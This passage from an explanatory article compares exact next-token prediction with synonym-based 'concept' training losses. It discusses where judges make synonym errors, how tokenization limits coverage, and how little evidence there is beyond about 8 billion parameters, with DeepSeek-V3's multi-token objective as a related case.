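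Exact prediction also doesn't require a judge to decide which words mean the same thing, because the text already contains the correct next token. Lists of synonyms depend on judgment, and Conceptizer's contain mistakes. In "light water reactor", "light" refers to ordinary water as opposed to heavy water, but in the Falcon3 models it counts towards a concept about illumination. The judge accepted "security" as a synonym for "safety" in 22 of 25 sentences but rejected it in the sun-safety passage. A stronger judge would make fewer mistakes, but the training target would still be limited by the distinctions it could make. A model trained with ordinary log loss can keep learning distinctions that no existing judge can make, because more text provides more evidence about them.

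Code and mathematics leave little room for synonyms. A programmer can choose almost any name for a variable, but every later use has to repeat it exactly. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign changes the answer. Zheng and Shani tried to filter code and mathematics out of the sentences they used to find synonyms. Their method also requires a word and at least one of its synonyms to each be a single token. Llama's tokenizer split 77% of the collected words in the training text into several tokens, and only 14% received a concept target. The concept losses therefore leave the training target unchanged for most text, including some of the text that matters most for reasoning.

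Finally, a model trained to predict exact tokens can generate text without a separate decoder. Moving wording from the main model into a decoder saves capacity only if the two together are smaller than one model that does both, or perform better than it does. A comparison that leaves out the decoder will overstate the saving.

### Evidence at larger scale

None of these experiments shows an alternative beating next-token prediction at frontier scale. Researchers have tested the concept losses only in further training, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. In pretraining, Meta scaled one Large Concept Model to 7 billion parameters, and the largest test of token superposition used a model with about 1 billion active parameters. Nous Research cautions that choosing settings for a frontier model would require a proper scaling study.

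DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters, was trained with a related objective, predicting later tokens as well as the next one. This gives the model more information about what is coming, but the added targets are also exact tokens, so the model still gets no credit for a synonym.
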